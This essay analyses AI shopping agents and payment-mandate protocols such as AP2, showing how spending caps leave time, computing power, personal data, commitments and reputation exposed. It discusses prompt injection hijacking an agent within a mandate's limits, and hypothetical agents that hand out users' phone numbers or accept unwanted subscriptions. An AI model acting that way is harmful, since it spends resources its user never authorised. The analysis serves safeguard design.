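# What spending limits on AI agents leave unprotected: time, computing power, attention, personal data, commitments and reputation

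## Payment limits, preference cycles and resources without a price

An AI shopping agent is software that finds a product, fills in the delivery and payment details and places the order for a user, the person or firm that instructed it. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an air purifier and caps its spending at $200. The agent spends an hour comparing forty models and chooses one at $204. The shop takes $15 off for customers who leave a mobile number, so the agent enters the user's. The order form also has a pre-ticked box for replacement filters, with the first set free and a new set every three months at $35, and the agent leaves it ticked. The payment comes to $189, so a check against the cap would correctly find nothing wrong with it. But the shop now has a phone number it can call or sell, the user has a subscription to cancel, and another company has to pay for an hour of computing.

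A $200 cap is realistic. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks orders across the fraud-prevention company's merchant network, puts the average agent-placed order in the 2026 peak season at $218, against $98 for direct purchases. The network recorded 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season, but from a tiny base. The payment processor Stripe handled about $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026); its total for the same days a year earlier was $40 billion. People seem more willing to let AI help them shop than to let it make purchases. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions.

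According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), a transacting agent differs from a chatbot in its power to make binding commitments. Payments are one of several kinds of commitment, and the kind that a spending mandate governs.

A mandate turns the user's limit into a signed statement that a computer can check. In AP2, an open protocol for agent payments that Google announced in September 2025, a user who is present sees and approves the finished order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also lets a user who will be away sign conditions in advance. The agent then assembles an order that it judges to meet them, the merchant checks the goods against the conditions, and the provider of the payment credentials checks the payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes instructions to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 and to get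 two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000.

The specification requires the verifiers to run this test in deterministic code, without a language model, so they would reject a payment of $201 even if a merchant's sales page had persuaded the agent to make it. Most agents do not yet shop this way. On Forter's network, only 20% of agent orders in the week of November 23 went through a commerce protocol, the kind of system AP2 works within.

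### Why the user bears the loss

When an agent chooses badly, the software cannot be held liable because it is not a legal entity. US law mostly holds the user responsible instead. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says section 14 of the Act probably binds users to deals that an agent makes without human review. An important exception lets a person cancel a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. A company cannot remove this right in its terms, but it can provide the opportunity by showing a confirmation prompt, which is partly why many agents still ask before they buy.

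Retailers and banks have been writing the same allocation of responsibility into their own rules. TechSpot reported that since March 2026 Target's terms have treated purchases by an authorized agent as "transactions authorized by you", even when the agent buys the wrong item. According to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*, the terms also make the user responsible for reviewing what the agent did and promptly reporting anything unauthorized, so they require the user's attention as well as money. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported that major US banks warned customers in November that they could be financially responsible for their agents' mistakes.

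A New York enforcement attorney disagreed at a banking conference the same month, arguing that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). One practical obstacle is that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Even if the attorney's rule became law, it would do little for the owner of the air purifier, whose agent didn't exceed its instructions because the owner never mentioned phone numbers. A refund would also leave the shop with the owner's number.

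### Going around in circles

An agent can be harmed by the way its choices fit together, as well as by single mistakes. Decision theorists have a standard way of showing this, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) illustrated with three cities in *AGI-08 Talk*. A traveler prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, the traveler goes to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. Each leg is an improvement by the traveler's own standards, but the whole trip uses up time and energy and ends where it began, so the traveler sets off again.

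Preferences with this shape form a preference cycle. A money pump is a series of willing trades that takes an agent around the cycle and leaves it with less. The name is a little misleading, because money is only one of the resources an agent can lose this way. On Omohundro's definition, an exploited system is one that gives up resources and gets nothing in return that it values itself. The traveler pays nobody and no adversary is involved, though Omohundro adds that adversaries have an incentive to look for flaws like this and profit from them.

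In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a version in which a dean exploits a new professor's preferences. It is 1955, and the professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The professor would rather have contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. But the professor prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it offers more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges $20 per swap. After three swaps, the professor holds contract A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean offers contract C again.

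A $200 cap would stop this dean after ten swaps. But if each swap took an hour of the professor's Saturday instead of money, the pump would work just as well, because the cap doesn't limit time. Gustafsson's argument already covers this case. It requires only that the agent end up with something certainly worse in one respect it cares about and the same in all others.

An agent that foresees the whole sequence can avoid completing the cycle. It knows that at the third swap it would pay to get A back, so taking the second swap means ending with A and a loss. It likes that less than C, so it stops at C. Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers. The agent holds A, and the exploiter offers to let it pay a little now to keep A for good. If it declines, the exploiter offers B, and if it declines that too, C. Reasoning backward, the agent would take C over A at the last step, so it would take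 B over C at the middle step, and declining now therefore means ending with B. It prefers A to B even after the small payment, so it pays to keep what it already had.

Philosophers care about foresight because they want to prove that cyclic preferences are irrational, and losing to someone who knows more than you does not prove this. But a user loses just as much whether or not the loss proves anything about rationality. A shopping agent seldom knows which offer will come next, while its counterparty (the merchant, website or other agent it is dealing with) often does. When it does, the simple pump is enough to exploit the agent.

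Whether real agents have cyclic preferences is an empirical question. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that arguments of this kind apply only to entities with preferences that their choices could thwart. Omohundro expected competition to eliminate such flaws, since other agents exploit them and the losses create a reason to fix them. AI Impacts is more doubtful about how strong that pressure is, because the system or its maker has to be able to detect the flaw, and the likely loss has to be large enough to justify fixing it. Both conditions look harder to meet when an agent gives away phone numbers than when it wastes dollars, partly because wasted dollars show up on a statement.

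### Six resources outside the cap

A user can lose at least six things through an agent without any payment that the mandate counts:

- Time goes on waiting in for a delivery, sending back the wrong item or sitting on hold to cancel a subscription.
- Computing power is the processing the agent consumes while it searches, compares and haggles.
- Attention goes on confirmation prompts, alerts and checking what the agent did.
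- Personal data covers the phone number, the address and the purchase history, and also anything the agent lets slip about how much the user would be willing to pay.
- Contractual commitments, such as automatic renewals and minimum terms, leave the user less free to choose differently later.
- Reputation is the user's standing with merchants, platforms and other people, which an agent can damage by canceling orders or posting reviews in the user's name.

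Someone may still be charged for a resource described here as unpriced. Computing power, for example, has a price. A firm that runs its own agents gets an invoice from a cloud or model provider, and a person with a subscription may use up a monthly allowance. In other cases, the agent's maker pays first. Meta's Muse agent is free to use, and Landymore reports that Meta hopes to offset the running costs, which are higher for agents than for chatbots, with fees on the purchases they make. In each case, the $189 that the verifier compared with the cap excludes the cost of the hour. A check on today's payment also misses the filter subscription's $35 charges, because they come later.

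### Three sources of loss

An agent can lose these resources through a preference cycle, an inconsistent exchange rate, or ordinary error or deception. A remedy for one cause may not address the others, so the evidence has to be sorted by cause.

An agent whose preferences form a cycle can give away a user's personal data without spending any money, so a payment limit would not stop it. Suppose the agent prefers mobile plan B to A, C to B, and A to C, and each switch is free but requires a new registration form. After three switches, the user is back on plan A, and the providers have three completed forms.

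An agent that trades data for money at inconsistent rates can lose the user money even without a preference cycle. Suppose it gives one shop the user's phone number for a $5 discount, then pays another shop $20 extra for a checkout that does not ask for the number. The user ends up $15 down, with one shop holding the number. If the agent had refused the discount and given the number to the second shop instead, one shop would still hold the number and the user would have kept the $15. If the user minds either shop having the number equally, the agent's pair of choices is dominated, meaning that another available pair was better in one respect and worse in none. Each purchase looks reasonable by itself, and both may be well under the spending cap. This can happen without anyone exploiting the agent, although a counterparty who learned where the agent sells data cheaply could ask for it there.

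An agent with consistent preferences can still make mistakes or be deceived. It may guess at what its instructions leave out and take on obligations that the user never intended, a risk that Stanford Law School describes. A coalition of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and raise the risk of scams and fraud (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

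An agent can also be consistent and wrong about what its user values. If it assigns no value to the user's phone number in any shop, its preferences contain no cycle to exploit and no conflicting rates to find. By its own values, it loses nothing when it gives the number away. Omohundro's definition fits a system that pursues its own goals. For an agent acting on someone else's behalf, the definition has to use the user's values to measure the loss, because the user bears it.

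The air purifier order alone is not enough to tell whether the agent's exchange rates conflict, it made an error or it was deceived. If the same agent pays elsewhere to keep the number private, its exchange rates conflict. If it gives the number to everyone who asks and the user minds, it is making an error, and if the shop disguised the renewal, the agent was deceived.

A cap on money works without that diagnosis. It blocks an overpayment whether the cause was a preference cycle, a bad exchange rate or a fraud, but it can't block a loss that takes some form other than a payment. Whether it leaves most losses possible depends on how much agents actually lose in each of the six resources outside the cap, and on how much of that loss other safeguards already prevent. Simply counting the resources outside the cap is a poor measure, because a leaked phone number may do a user far less harm than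 an agent without a cap could do by spending money for a minute.

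## What a spending mandate checks

A spending mandate can fix the goods, shop, card and date of a purchase as well as the amount. Version 0.2 of AP2 does this with ten constraints, which are conditions that a computer can test. Eight apply to the payment and two to the order. All ten describe a purchase, but an agent can waste a lot of its user's time or expose personal data before it buys anything, or without ever buying anything.

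### Who signs and who checks

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product, builds the order and presents the mandates. The merchant sells the goods. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a token that stands in for them. The merchant payment processor takes the payment. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate, and it is the only role that has to run without a language model. One company may play several or all of these roles.

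The roles are separate because the protocol does not rely on the agent being trustworthy. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message takes over a language model, and therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. The agent still drafts the mandates, but the trusted surface shows them to the user, and other parties later check how the agent uses them.

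Each purchase needs two mandates. The merchant uses the checkout mandate to check the goods, and the credential provider uses the payment mandate to check the payment. The card network, if there is one, also checks the payment mandate, and the payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the order. Both mandates contain a hash of the order, a short code that changes if anything in the order changes. A thief who stole the payment mandate could not attach it to a different order, because the hashes would not match.

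Both mandates come in an open and a closed form. A closed mandate approves one finished order, and a user who is present signs it directly. An open mandate holds the constraints that an absent user has signed in advance and identifies a cryptographic key belonging to the agent. The agent later writes the closed mandates for its chosen order and signs them with that key. The verifiers receive both forms and check the closed one against the open one. The constraints therefore apply only when the user is away, and a user who is present has to check the order by reading it.

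This arrangement leaves the merchant to check the goods, even though it gains from the sale. The payment firms may never see the order itself, because AP2 shares each mandate only with the parties that need it. A merchant that approved an order outside the constraints would leave evidence, because it has to return a signed receipt. If the user notices the problem and complains, anyone settling the dispute can compare the receipt with both mandates.

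### The ten constraints

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the eight payment constraints, and AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines the two for the order.

| Constraint | What the verifier tests |
|---|---|
| **On the payment** | |
| Amount range | The payment is in the right currency, at or below a maximum and, if the mandate sets one, at or above a minimum |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones under the same mandate comes to no more than a set total |
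| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the agent last used the mandate, and it has uses left |
| Allowed payees | The recipient is on a list |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on a list |
| Allowed payment initiators | The firm that starts the payment for the user is on a list |
| Execution date | The payment date falls within a set period |
| Reference | The payment belongs to the checkout mandate that the user signed with it |
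| **On the order** | |
| Allowed merchants | The seller is on a list |
| Line items | The order contains the required quantity of acceptable products and nothing else |

Budget and agent recurrence work as a pair. A user could let an agent buy once a month, up to twelve times, for no more than $1,000 in total, and the verifier would have to keep count. Agent recurrence controls how often the agent may reuse a mandate. Despite its name, it does not limit subscriptions, so an order that signs the user up for automatic renewals can pass this check.

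The line items test is the strictest of the ten. Suppose the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. AP2 suggests treating the test as a flow problem. The verifier links each requirement to every product in the basket that would satisfy it, then works out the largest number of units it can match without using anything twice. The order passes only if that number equals both the number of units the user required and the number in the basket. A basket of red shoes and socks passes because all three numbers are two. If the basket also contains the blue shoes, the order fails because the basket holds three units and the verifier can still match only two.

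A shop therefore can't add an extra product to the basket, even a free one. In the air purifier order, this test would catch the replacement filters if the shop listed the free first set as a product. If the shop instead recorded the filter plan as a setting on the purifier or a clause in its terms, the basket would contain only the air purifier and the order would pass.

Some ordinary instructions are hard to express as constraints. For the user who wanted two concert tickets near the stage for $1,000, a verifier can enforce the $1,000, but it can enforce "near the stage" only if somebody turns that phrase into a list of acceptable ticket codes. When a constraint is unresolved, AP2 lets the merchant or the credential provider return an error, which brings the user back to approve the finished order.

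### A $199 pair of shoes

The specification's example is an order for limited-edition gold sneakers in a women's size 9. The open checkout mandate allows one pair, identified by a product code that includes the size, from a shop called Demo Merchant. The open payment mandate allows a payment of $0 to $200, names the same shop as the only payee and refers to the checkout mandate. Both expire an hour after signing.

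The shop then signs an order for one pair at $199, with standard shipping and 30-day returns. The agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199 on a card ending in 4242, and a closed checkout mandate for the order. According to the timestamps, it signs them 13 and 19 seconds after the open mandates were issued. The credential provider compares $199 with the $200 maximum, checks the currency and the payee, and confirms that the payment belongs to the right checkout mandate. The shop compares the product code, the quantity and its own name with what the user allowed, and all of these checks pass, as they should.

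Now suppose the shop keeps the price but changes standard shipping to delivery in ten weeks and "30-day returns" to "final sale", so the user can't return the shoes if they don't fit. The new order has a new fingerprint, but the agent writes its closed mandates for whatever order it has accepted, so the fingerprints still match. Each of the ten constraints gives the same result as before, because none of them covers returns or shipping.

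The signatures protect the user if the merchant changes the terms later, but not if the terms were bad from the beginning. The merchant signed an order that included the return policy, so it can't credibly claim in June that a May sale with 30-day returns was final.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of standard messages for searching catalogs and placing orders, works with AP2 and has the same gap. A UCP checkout must include links, such as those to the shop's privacy policy and terms of service, and may include return and refund policies for particular items. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the merchant's signature covers all of this. Before completing the order, the merchant must also confirm that its terms match the current session, but the extension names only the order's identifier, totals and line items for that comparison.

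Another weakness of links is that a signature protects only the address, so a shop could rewrite the terms of service on the linked page without invalidating the signature. Policies written into the order are safer, and UCP's *Schema Reference* provides for the completed order to keep a copy of the policies that applied at checkout. Contract law determines whether the terms behind a link bind the user, but none of the constraints requires a verifier to read them.

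### Everything before the checkout

The checks also come late. In AP2's sequence for an absent user, the agent talks to merchants, assembles a cart and goes to the checkout, where the merchant signs the order and asks for a mandate. The agent sends nothing to a verifier before then. This boundary is deliberate. AP2's documentation describes it as a security feature inside a commerce protocol, and that protocol handles catalogs and changes to the checkout.

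Through UCP, an agent can search a catalog, look up store locations, ask a business questions in ordinary language, build a cart and start a hotel booking, all without a mandate. When a shop and a shopping platform have agreed to use AP2, UCP requires a mandate with the request that completes the checkout.

Those earlier requests can carry personal data. Carts and checkouts both have optional fields for the buyer's details and for context, such as a region, a postal code and a description of what the buyer wants. One of UCP's example descriptions is "looking for a gift under $50". The reference recommends that context not identify the buyer, and it allows platforms to reveal the details gradually. Even so, a shop that reads that description learns the buyer's limit before quoting a price.

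The mandates themselves reveal much less. They use selective disclosure, which lets the agent show some parts of a signed document and hide the rest without invalidating the signature. AP2 requires the agent to reveal only what a verifier needs for its test, so a shop on a list of five approved merchants doesn't have to learn the names of the other four. The $200 maximum goes to the payment firms and not to the merchant, unless the merchant also performs one of their roles, so the shoe shop would not have to learn that the user was willing to pay another dollar. But if the agent put "under $200" in the context field, it would reveal the same number without any verifier detecting it.

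Rejecting an order does not undo what came before it. Suppose the agent registers with a shop, negotiates for forty minutes and agrees on an order for $204. The credential provider rejects the order, so the user keeps the money, but the shop still has the registration form and the forty minutes of computing have been used. AP2 then lets the agent try again once it has a receipt for the rejection. A strict cap can therefore lengthen the search and increase the losses that the cap doesn't cover.

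No verifier checks an agent that buys nothing. In UCP's booking sessions, a hotel can hold a room temporarily while the agent completes the details. An agent could start bookings at five hotels and let four of the holds lapse. At most one of the bookings would reach a payment check, and the four hotels that held rooms without getting a booking might remember whose agent it was.

### How far the constraints bound a loss

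AP2's security documentation makes a stronger claim. It says that if prompt injection steers an agent towards a malicious product or a poor purchase, constraint checks ensure that the worst-case "financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded". AP2 doesn't define "logical impacts", but a natural reading is what the agent buys, from whom and when.

On that reading, much of the claim holds up. An attacker who took over the agent with the shoe mandate could not make it buy a watch, pay a stranger or make the purchase next week. The worst a single payment could do is buy one pair of gold sneakers for $200. That is a real achievement for a system designed on the assumption that an attacker may control its agent.

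The expiry time also protects more than money. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, which limits how long a hijacked agent stays dangerous. The expiry time is also the closest thing in the protocol to a limit on the agent's time. Under a mandate like the one for the shoes, an agent that spent a little over an hour comparing air purifiers would be too late to order one, but the expiry would not stop it from comparing them further.

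Even the financial limit is only as tight as the constraints in the mandate, which the agent drafts. If a draft accepts forty products from any shop, the user has to spot the problem on the trusted surface before signing.

The amount range also applies to each payment separately. To stop an agent from using one open mandate for several orders, AP2 relies mainly on the agent's software, which must not sign a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests putting this rule in ordinary code that the language model can't override. The payment firms may also reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. If the agent's software failed and the payment firms didn't check for duplicates, five $199 orders would each fall within a $200 limit. A budget constraint with a $200 total would stop the second order, because the verifier has to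 add up the payments.

Later charges are a similar case. The payment processor has to confirm that the token it receives is for the current order, so a shop should not be able to reuse it three months later to charge for the air purifier's $35 filters. The shop might still bill the user in some other way.

A mandate sets no limits outside the purchase. None of the ten constraints limits the phone numbers an agent gives out or the computing it uses, and none checks whether an order has a minimum term. An agent can cancel an order or post a review without presenting a mandate. AP2 recommends giving users a way to manage their active mandates and sending them notifications even while the agent works alone. Both measures give users more control but take some of their attention. AP2's claim fairly describes a single payment by a manipulated agent under a well-drafted mandate, but it is wrong as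 a description of everything the user could lose through such an agent.

### Other schemes and later additions

Mastercard and Google developed a related format called Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard released in March 2026. It links up to three signed credentials. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the first comes from the credential provider, identifies the user and lasts about a year. In the second, a user who won't be present for the purchase authorizes the agent for between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the third, which contains the final order and payment and lasts about five minutes. The second credential lasts much longer than the hour in AP2's example, which suits an agent waiting for a price to drop but also gives an attacker more time.

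The constraints are close to AP2's. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, lists merchants and line items for the checkout. For the payment, it lists payees, amount ranges, budgets, recurrence and a reference. Mastercard also separates what a machine can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptive fields such as brand, color and size, which only provide context. One of its examples is an instruction to buy "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". A verifier can enforce the price limit and the choice of shop. But if the user's preferred size appears only in a descriptive field, a racket in the wrong size would pass, and the user would have to send it back.

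Mastercard's chief digital officer introduced the format with a broader aim, asking how we know that an agent is doing exactly what we asked "and nothing more" (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). Verifiable Intent can provide good evidence that the agent did what we asked, at least where the instructions concern price and merchant. Showing that it did nothing more is harder, because the agent's credential records the order and the payment but not what the agent told four other shops along the way.

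The Agentic Commerce Protocol divides the work in a similar way. Its *Changelog* (2025) lists two specifications in the protocol's first release that September, one for checkout and one for delegated payment.

AP2's list of constraints could still grow. Google and Mastercard contributed their two schemes to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group known for replacing passwords with passkeys. The alliance announced the work on April 28, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance says the contributions are a starting point for a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still calling on the industry to establish open standards, in World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). AP2's documentation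 is still at version 0.2, with the same ten constraints.

AP2 lets developers define new constraints without waiting for the working group, and the IETF draft proposes a whole new family of them. Each new constraint needs a unique name, a data format and a procedure for testing it, and the test can use only information that the verifier receives. A constraint requiring 30-day returns would be fairly easy to add, because the shoe order already states its return policy. A limit on how many shops learn the user's phone number would be much harder, because a verifier at one shop's checkout has no record of what the agent typed into other shops' forms.

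## How a preference cycle drains a resource outside the cap

One action by an agent can use up several of the user's resources, so it helps to list what the user has as quantities: money, minutes, tokens, undisclosed facts and free commitments. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, and providers usually bill for computing by the token. Undisclosed facts are those a counterparty doesn't know yet. Free commitments are slots, such as a night away or a monthly bill, that no contract has filled. Attention and reputation belong on the list too, but are harder to count.

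Suppose the list starts at $2, 180 minutes, 500,000 tokens, 12 facts and 3 slots, and the cap is also $2. Each action the agent takes subtracts from some entries and may add to others. The cap stops the agent from spending more than $2. It sets no lower limit for the other four entries, and it protects them only when the actions that use them up also cost money.

Money isn't special in the theory. Gustafsson points out that people who don't prefer having more money can lose it freely without being irrational. Which resources belong on the list depends on the user's values, not the agent's, because the user bears the losses.

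### Three hotels

A user needs a room for a conference and is waiting to hear which hotel the agent books before arranging anything else. Three hotels, the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar, charge the same price and allow free cancellation. The agent compares two hotels at a time on distance, reviews and room size, and moves the reservation to whichever is better on at least two of these criteria.

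The Birch is the nearest, followed by the Alder and then the Cedar. The Alder has the best reviews, followed by the Cedar and then the Birch. The Cedar has the largest rooms, followed by the Birch and then the Alder. An agent that prefers whichever hotel is better on two of these three criteria will switch from the Alder to the Birch, which is nearer and has larger rooms. It will then switch to the Cedar, which has better reviews and larger rooms, and then back to the Alder, which is nearer and has better reviews. Each comparison is sensible. Gustafsson lists this two-out-of-three rule among the sources of cyclic preferences.

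Each swap takes 2 minutes and 4,000 tokens but no money. This example assumes the hotels take reservations without a mandate, because AP2's limits on reusing one would otherwise interfere with the swaps. In one hour, the agent makes 30 swaps, or 10 full cycles, and ends up back at the Alder. The user's list now stands at $2, 120 minutes, 380,000 tokens, 12 facts and 3 slots. The user has lost an hour and 120,000 tokens and still has the original reservation.

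With a fee of $0.10 per swap and a $2 spending cap, the agent has to stop after 20 swaps. By then it has used 40 minutes and 80,000 tokens, and it is holding the Cedar, which it likes less than the Alder. The cap has saved the user some time, but only because each swap happened to have a fee.

If each swap carries a fee *p* and the cap on the total is *K*, the agent can make at most *K*/*p* swaps, which use up to 2*K*/*p* minutes and 4,000*K*/*p* tokens. At ten cents a swap, the $2 cap limits the waste to 40 minutes. At one cent it allows 400 minutes, which is more than the user has, and with no fee it sets no limit.

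A cycle can lose money even if only one step has a price. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a customer who pays a cent to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free. The customer ends up with the original slice and one cent less. If only the Birch charged the ten-cent fee, the same $2 would pay for 20 cycles, or 60 swaps, which would take the agent two hours and 240,000 tokens.

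If each paid swap cost one cent, a mandate that expired after an hour would stop the swaps after 30, long before the agent reached the cap. But it would not stop the searching or the free reservations, because a verifier checks the expiry time only when the agent presents the mandate. The agent could compare hotels all night and discover that the mandate had expired only when it tried to pay. It might then ask the user to sign a new one, which would take some of the user's attention. The agent's maker could program it to stop searching when the mandate expires, but the mandate itself would not enforce this.

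*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes the same danger in delegating decisions to a language model, since a counterparty can exploit a cycle in the model's choices to extract wealth from the person it acts for. The paper also finds that models' preferences vary with how the options are presented, so a counterparty might not need a three-way cycle. If an agent favored whichever hotel came first on a page, a booking site that reordered the page after every reservation could keep it switching between two hotels.

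### Losing without going in circles

An agent whose preferences contain no cycle can still waste a resource by trading it at inconsistent rates. Yudkowsky's example, taken from a psychology experiment published in 2000, is a hospital administrator named Robert. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Most participants were angry with him for even considering the question.

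Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a longer list of options. The liver saves one life for $1 million. A dialysis machine saves three lives for $100,000, and training nurses to insert central lines hygienically saves an expected 100 lives for $10,000. Suppose Robert cares only about how many lives he saves. If he buys the liver but not the dialysis machine, swapping those choices would save two more lives and leave him with $900,000 more. He can rule out improvements like this only by choosing as if every life had the same price.

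Robert doesn't have to believe in that price or even think of a number. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, any price in between fits his choices. Someone who finds it offensive to price privacy, as the participants found it offensive to price a child's life, can still check whether an agent's choices imply two incompatible prices for it.

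The argument holds only if the options are small enough to rearrange. If Robert has $4 million left and the next-best option costs $5 million, he may have to settle for a worse one he can afford. That choice would look inconsistent on a list of prices, but no rearrangement would save more lives.

The argument also works without money. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing. An agent could do the same with computing power and time. It might use 8,000 tokens to save its user two minutes, then make the user wait two minutes to save 5,000 tokens. The user would lose 3,000 tokens and save no time, and the loss would not count toward the spending cap.

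The same can happen with a phone number. Suppose an agent gives one shop the user's number for a $2 discount, then pays a second shop $10 to avoid giving it the number. The first choice implies that keeping the number from a shop is worth no more than $2, and the second implies that it is worth at least $10. If the agent had instead withheld the number from the first shop and given it to the second, the user would have lost the $2 discount but saved $10, a net gain of $8. In both cases, one shop has the number.

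*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) gives a formula that produces the same $8. The formula reassigns a buyer's choices among the occasions on which they were made, multiplies the price on each occasion by the actual choice minus the reassigned one, and adds up the results. If any reassignment gives a total above zero, the choices contain a money pump. Here, privacy cost $2 at the first shop, where the agent bought none, and $10 at the second, where it bought one unit. Switching the two choices gives 2 × (0 − 1) + 10 × (1 − 0) = 8.

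The $8 is a clear loss only if the two disclosures are equally bad, and showing that requires separate evidence. If the second shop sells its customer lists, paying $10 to keep the number from it may have been sensible. The formula also measures only losses that have a price. The three hotel rooms cost the same, so the formula gives zero for the swaps however the choices are rearranged, and a test based on money alone would miss the lost hour.

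### What a repeatable pump needs

The hotel agent can keep wasting hours, but the phone-number agent can't repeat its mistake with the same two shops, because one of them already has the number. A preference cycle can keep draining a resource only if each trade uses a little of it, there is enough of it to last, and the counterparty gains from the trades or at least doesn't mind them.

Each step has to be small enough for the agent to accept. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, so they would accept some loss, perhaps tiny, to get the thing they prefer. An agent might accept a two-minute delay for a nearer hotel with larger rooms, but it would probably refuse a delay of five hours. Time and tokens can be used in amounts small enough to fall within almost any margin.

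A phone number can't be given up a little at a time, since a shop either has it or doesn't. For goods that come only in whole units, Gustafsson proposes that the agent instead accept a chance of losing one. The exploiter then collects only some of the time but still risks nothing. An agent that would refuse to publish its user's number might accept a one-in-a-hundred risk that a hotel's marketing partner gets it. After 30 swaps, each carrying that risk, the chance that the partner had the number would be about 26%.

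The six unpriced resources meet the conditions to very different degrees.

| Resource | Smallest step | What ends the drain | Who gains or doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A minute or less | The user runs out of time or patience | Often nobody gains, but a firm that makes canceling slow may |
| Computing power | One token | An allowance or a limit on the bill runs out | A provider that charges by the token gains |
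| Attention | One alert or prompt | The user stops reading the prompts | A seller with bad terms may gain |
| Personal data | One fact given to one party | Every party has all the facts it asks for | The recipient gains |
| Commitments | One contract or renewal | A minimum term blocks the next swap, or the user has no room for another contract | The seller gains |
| Reputation | One cancellation or complaint | Counterparties refuse to deal with the agent | Most counterparties mind |

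Time and computing power are the easiest resources for a preference cycle to drain. Each swap takes the same amount of time, however many the agent makes, and the swaps can use up all the time the user has left before the conference. They can also use up computing power until a limit on the account stops them. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee would have more reason to set such a limit than one that charges by the token, because it pays for the waste itself.

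Personal data runs out differently, because an agent can reveal a given fact to a given party only once. An agent that fills in a form at each switch tells every provider something new on its first trip around the three mobile plans, but by the second trip the providers already have the forms. If the user has 12 facts to protect, the agent can make at most 36 new disclosures to the three providers. However, some facts, such as the user's location and the price they would pay tonight, will have changed by next week, so a provider could learn them again.

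A long contract can stop a cycle after one step. If the second mobile plan has a 12-month minimum term, the agent can't switch to the third without paying to leave or keeping both. Even so, that one step may leave the user worse off than an hour of hotel swaps would.

The drain on reputation is limited in a different way, by objections from the people the agent deals with. In the free version of the hotel example, each hotel gets 10 bookings and 10 cancellations in an hour. A hotel that noticed might block the agent, which would save the user's remaining time but leave the user without an account at that hotel.

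People have looked for money pumps in ordinary life and found few. In *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online forum discussion, one writer couldn't think of a good example after months of trying. One of the writer's explanations is that pumps are common but take labor, time, attention or status instead of money, so nobody recognizes them. Other participants argue that victims either go broke or realize what is happening, or that finding someone's preference cycle costs more than exploiting it would earn.

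One participant describes an acquaintance who would buy a game console, realize he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console at a large loss and do the same again a few months later. Another replies that the acquaintance was just bad at budgeting. The participants also discuss a fictional swindler who accepts the sandwiches his classmates share with him, then sells them back when the classmates are hungry. Both trades look good to the classmates because they give up food in the first and money in the second. An agent could make a similar pair of trades by giving an email address to every shop that asked and later paying a service to remove it from their mailing lists.

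These examples are anecdotes and guesses, and the lack of better ones is some evidence that pumps rarely last long among people. Pumps could last longer with agents. An agent can make many more choices in a day than a person can, and it may begin each task with no memory of the last one, so it doesn't learn from earlier losses. Several participants point out that someone who keeps gambling may be paying for the excitement, but the user gets no excitement from an agent's 30 hotel swaps. Gustafsson's argument shows that a loss is possible, but he says explicitly that it doesn't aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Only measurements of real agents can show how often such losses happen.

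### Could a better agent avoid the pump?

An agent that looked ahead would see that it was returning to the Alder. Foresight would stop the simple version of the pump after one swap, as it did for the professor and the dean. But in the simple version, offers disappear when the agent declines them, whereas hotel rooms usually stay on the page after the agent declines them.

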